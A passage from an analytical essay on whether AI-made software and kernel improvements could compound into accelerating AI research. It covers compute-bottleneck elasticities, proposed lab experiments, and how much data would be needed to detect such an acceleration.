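*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses the 30x case as its example. The limit changes enormously over a range of elasticities that no existing data can narrow, and the Epoch AI post acknowledges that no good estimate exists. Of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, 2.58 is higher than every elasticity in the table, and the other, roughly zero, is lower than all of them.

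A bottleneck can also push the ratio from above 1 to below 1. Suppose that after full automation the three elasticities are 2, 0.5 and 1.2, so the ratio starts at 1.2 and progress accelerates at first. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.83, the second elasticity falls as labour grows faster than compute. The ratio drops to about 1 once labour has grown fivefold, ending the acceleration, and to about 0.7 once labour has grown a hundredfold.

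The strongest evidence for a tight bottleneck is that some improvements seem to need large experiments. Josephson reported in May 2025, from work at the University of Chicago's XLab, that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. But the Transformer and two other major advances in model design all first appeared in experiments roughly ten million times smaller than today's leading training runs. A method that works best at large scale can still show enough promise in a small test for a good researcher to pursue it.

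There is also a historical argument against a tight bottleneck. Compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, and if compute and researchers' labor were strong complements, the scarcer one should have nearly halted progress, which hasn't happened. But this argument is weaker if the input that matters is the number of experiments near the size of a leading model, because the size of those experiments has grown along with the supply of compute.

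METR's finding makes an elasticity as low as 0.5 less likely, unless compute for experiments also grew faster, but most of the cases in the table remain possible.

### Why a faster kernel is a weak link

In Davidson's chain, a kernel improvement counts as saved compute, and its effect on later gains depends on what the lab does with the saving. The table uses the same elasticities as before (0.8, 0.55 and 1.2) and Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 for compute. It assumes the improvement cuts the relevant computing time by 1%.

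| Use of the saving | First effect on capability | Eventual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the final training run early | None, but the model arrives sooner | Close to none |
| Train the final model for the full time | 1% | 2.1% |
| Run more experiments | 0.55% | 1.2% |
| Serve more customers | None | None, unless the revenue pays for research |

Training the model for the full time has the largest effect, but 1% more effective compute adds only about 0.06 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 2.1% is also the most favourable case, because it assumes that every later model gets the same benefit. It doesn't apply to a kernel that the next generation of chips makes obsolete.

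*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a deeper reason why such gains can't sustain an acceleration by themselves. In its model, AI has to use less and less compute on the research tasks it can already do, and take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Without the takeover, people doing the remaining tasks become the bottleneck, and without the efficiency gains, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more work. Each condition has its own measure of returns, which has to exceed 1. The baseline estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations, though according to the paper this shouldn't be read as the probability of an explosion.

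Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, so cheaper AI labour may be what is in short supply. A kernel that speeds up serving directly makes that labour cheaper. If OpenAI used its 20% cut in serving costs for research agents, the same chips could run 25% more of them. But the model omits compute for experiments, which those extra agents would also need.

A kernel can also be improved only up to its maximum efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI systems become about 2.5 times as efficient every year. Even if all of a laboratory's computing ran through one kernel at half its maximum efficiency, perfecting that kernel would produce a one-time gain equal to about nine months of growth at that rate. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to produce "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress accelerates while AI improves one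 part of the system and stalls when the other parts become the constraint.

The last row of the table allows for feedback through money. Cheaper serving can increase revenue, which pays for more chips and researchers. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate and slower loop. It is hard to measure because laboratories still fund much of their spending with investors' money, so a budget can grow because of expectations before any savings appear in the accounts.

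### Testing successive models on the same code

A laboratory could test the first step by saving a copy of its training stack and giving each new model the same budget to improve that copy. Budgets should be equal in dollars as well as time, because newer models may cost more to run. Each model should get several attempts, because luck makes a large difference, and no model should have been trained on the earlier solutions.

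The laboratory would learn more by running an old and a new model on both the old stack and the current one, which includes the old model's improvements. The results might look like this, with invented numbers for the average gain per search:

| | Old stack | Current stack |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| New model | 1.6% | 1.0% |

The new model is better at the job, since it finds 1.6 times as much as the old one on either stack. But the current stack is harder to improve because the easy gains are gone. In ordinary work, the laboratory would see only the old model on the old stack and the new model on the current one. It would record a 1% gain each time and might conclude that nothing had changed.

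Anthropic's speed test, in which Claude's speedup rose from 3-fold to 52-fold in 11 months, resembles the left-hand column. It shows that newer models are better at this kind of search, but not that older models' discoveries helped improve the newer ones. More chips, more data and human ideas could explain all of the improvement.

To test for compounding, a laboratory could train two models on the same chips for the same time, one with a year's worth of AI-made improvements and one without, and have both search the same code for further improvements. The difference in what they find would measure how much the earlier improvements help AI find new ones. The test uses a whole year's improvements because the effect of a single 1% gain would be too small to distinguish from noise. Small models would cost less to train, though they might miss improvements that only help at large scale.

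### Do the finds shrink?

If AI is only using up a stock of easy gains, the gains it finds should get smaller as a component approaches the limit set by the hardware. The laboratory can plot the gain from each search against the room left for improvement. If the gains shrink in line with that room, the searches are as good as before and the component is close to that limit.

Diminishing gains in one component don't rule out feedback, because AI could move on to another. The total across all components is more informative, provided it includes new ones as they appear. In Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty's apple-picking model of AI research, each AI system can pick apples up to a certain height. A new system quickly picks the ones its predecessor couldn't reach and then slows down, so each release produces a burst of gains followed by a lull. If the bursts grew from one release to the next,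 that would suggest that capability is rising faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems, but it wouldn't show that earlier gains had caused the growth.

### Tracing savings to later finds

A company could also record how many chip-hours each improvement freed, which experiments used them, and which later improvements came from those experiments. If gains totalling 10% led to further gains of 2% this way, the feedback ratio through saved compute would seem to be 0.2.

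That would probably be an overestimate. Chips are interchangeable, so an important experiment that happened to run on freed chips would have run anyway. The saving actually added the experiments at the bottom of the researchers' list, which would otherwise have had to wait. The laboratory could get a fairer estimate by giving the freed chip time to randomly chosen teams and comparing their results with those of teams that got none. If it gives most of the savings to customers instead, little feedback can occur by this route, and the company's own records would be enough to confirm this.

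### A step or a change of slope

The remaining test is to track the slope of a laboratory's overall progress over time. If the numbers of people and chips keep growing at the old rate, a one-off gain leaves the slope unchanged, while feedback with a ratio below 1 steepens the slope until it settles at a new constant value. A ratio above 1 makes the slope keep rising.

A steeper but constant slope is the hardest pattern to interpret, because a new training method can produce one for as long as researchers are still exploiting it, and so can a large batch of one-off gains spread over a year. How long the slope lasts helps to distinguish these causes from compounding, because Cotra argues that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. If Anthropic's pace were still double the old one in 2029, without faster growth in staff or compute, a single burst of gains in 2025 would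 be a poor explanation.

### How small an acceleration could anyone detect?

METR's estimate for Anthropic shows how much data such a test needs. Its 95% interval for the new pace relative to the old, as Bot Mutiny reports, runs from 1.5 to 2.8. A 95% interval spans about 3.92 standard errors, so in logarithms, which suit ratios, the standard error is

(ln 2.8 − ln 1.5) ÷ 3.92 ≈ 0.16, or about 16%

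This is an approximation, because the interval isn't quite symmetric around 1.9 even in logarithms.

A change must be about 2.8 times the standard error to have an 80% chance of being detected. With data as noisy as METR's, the smallest acceleration that meets this threshold is about 56%. Detecting a 5% acceleration would require a standard error of about 1.8%, roughly one-ninth as large. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so the laboratory would need roughly 80 times as much independent data.

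| Acceleration to detect | Independent data needed, relative to METR's |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 80 times |
| 10% | About 22 times |
| 25% | About 4 times |
| 50% | About 1.2 times |

Anthropic can't release 80 times as many models, and testing the same models on more benchmarks would add little, because a model's scores tend to rise and fall together. Waiting would help more, since a slope becomes much easier to measure over a longer period. If new models kept arriving at the same rate and their errors were independent, a record about four and a half times as long on both sides of the change would be enough. That would still require more than four years of data after the change, with no other break in the trend, and Anthropic can't extend its record from before October 2025.

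These calculations also account only for random noise. METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the data, and more data of the same kind wouldn't show which analysis is right.

Strong feedback would be detectable sooner. If the pace rose by 20% every year, it would be 56% higher after about two and a half years, a large enough increase to detect even with measurements as noisy as METR's. By then the laboratory would have made progress that would have taken more than three years at the earlier pace.
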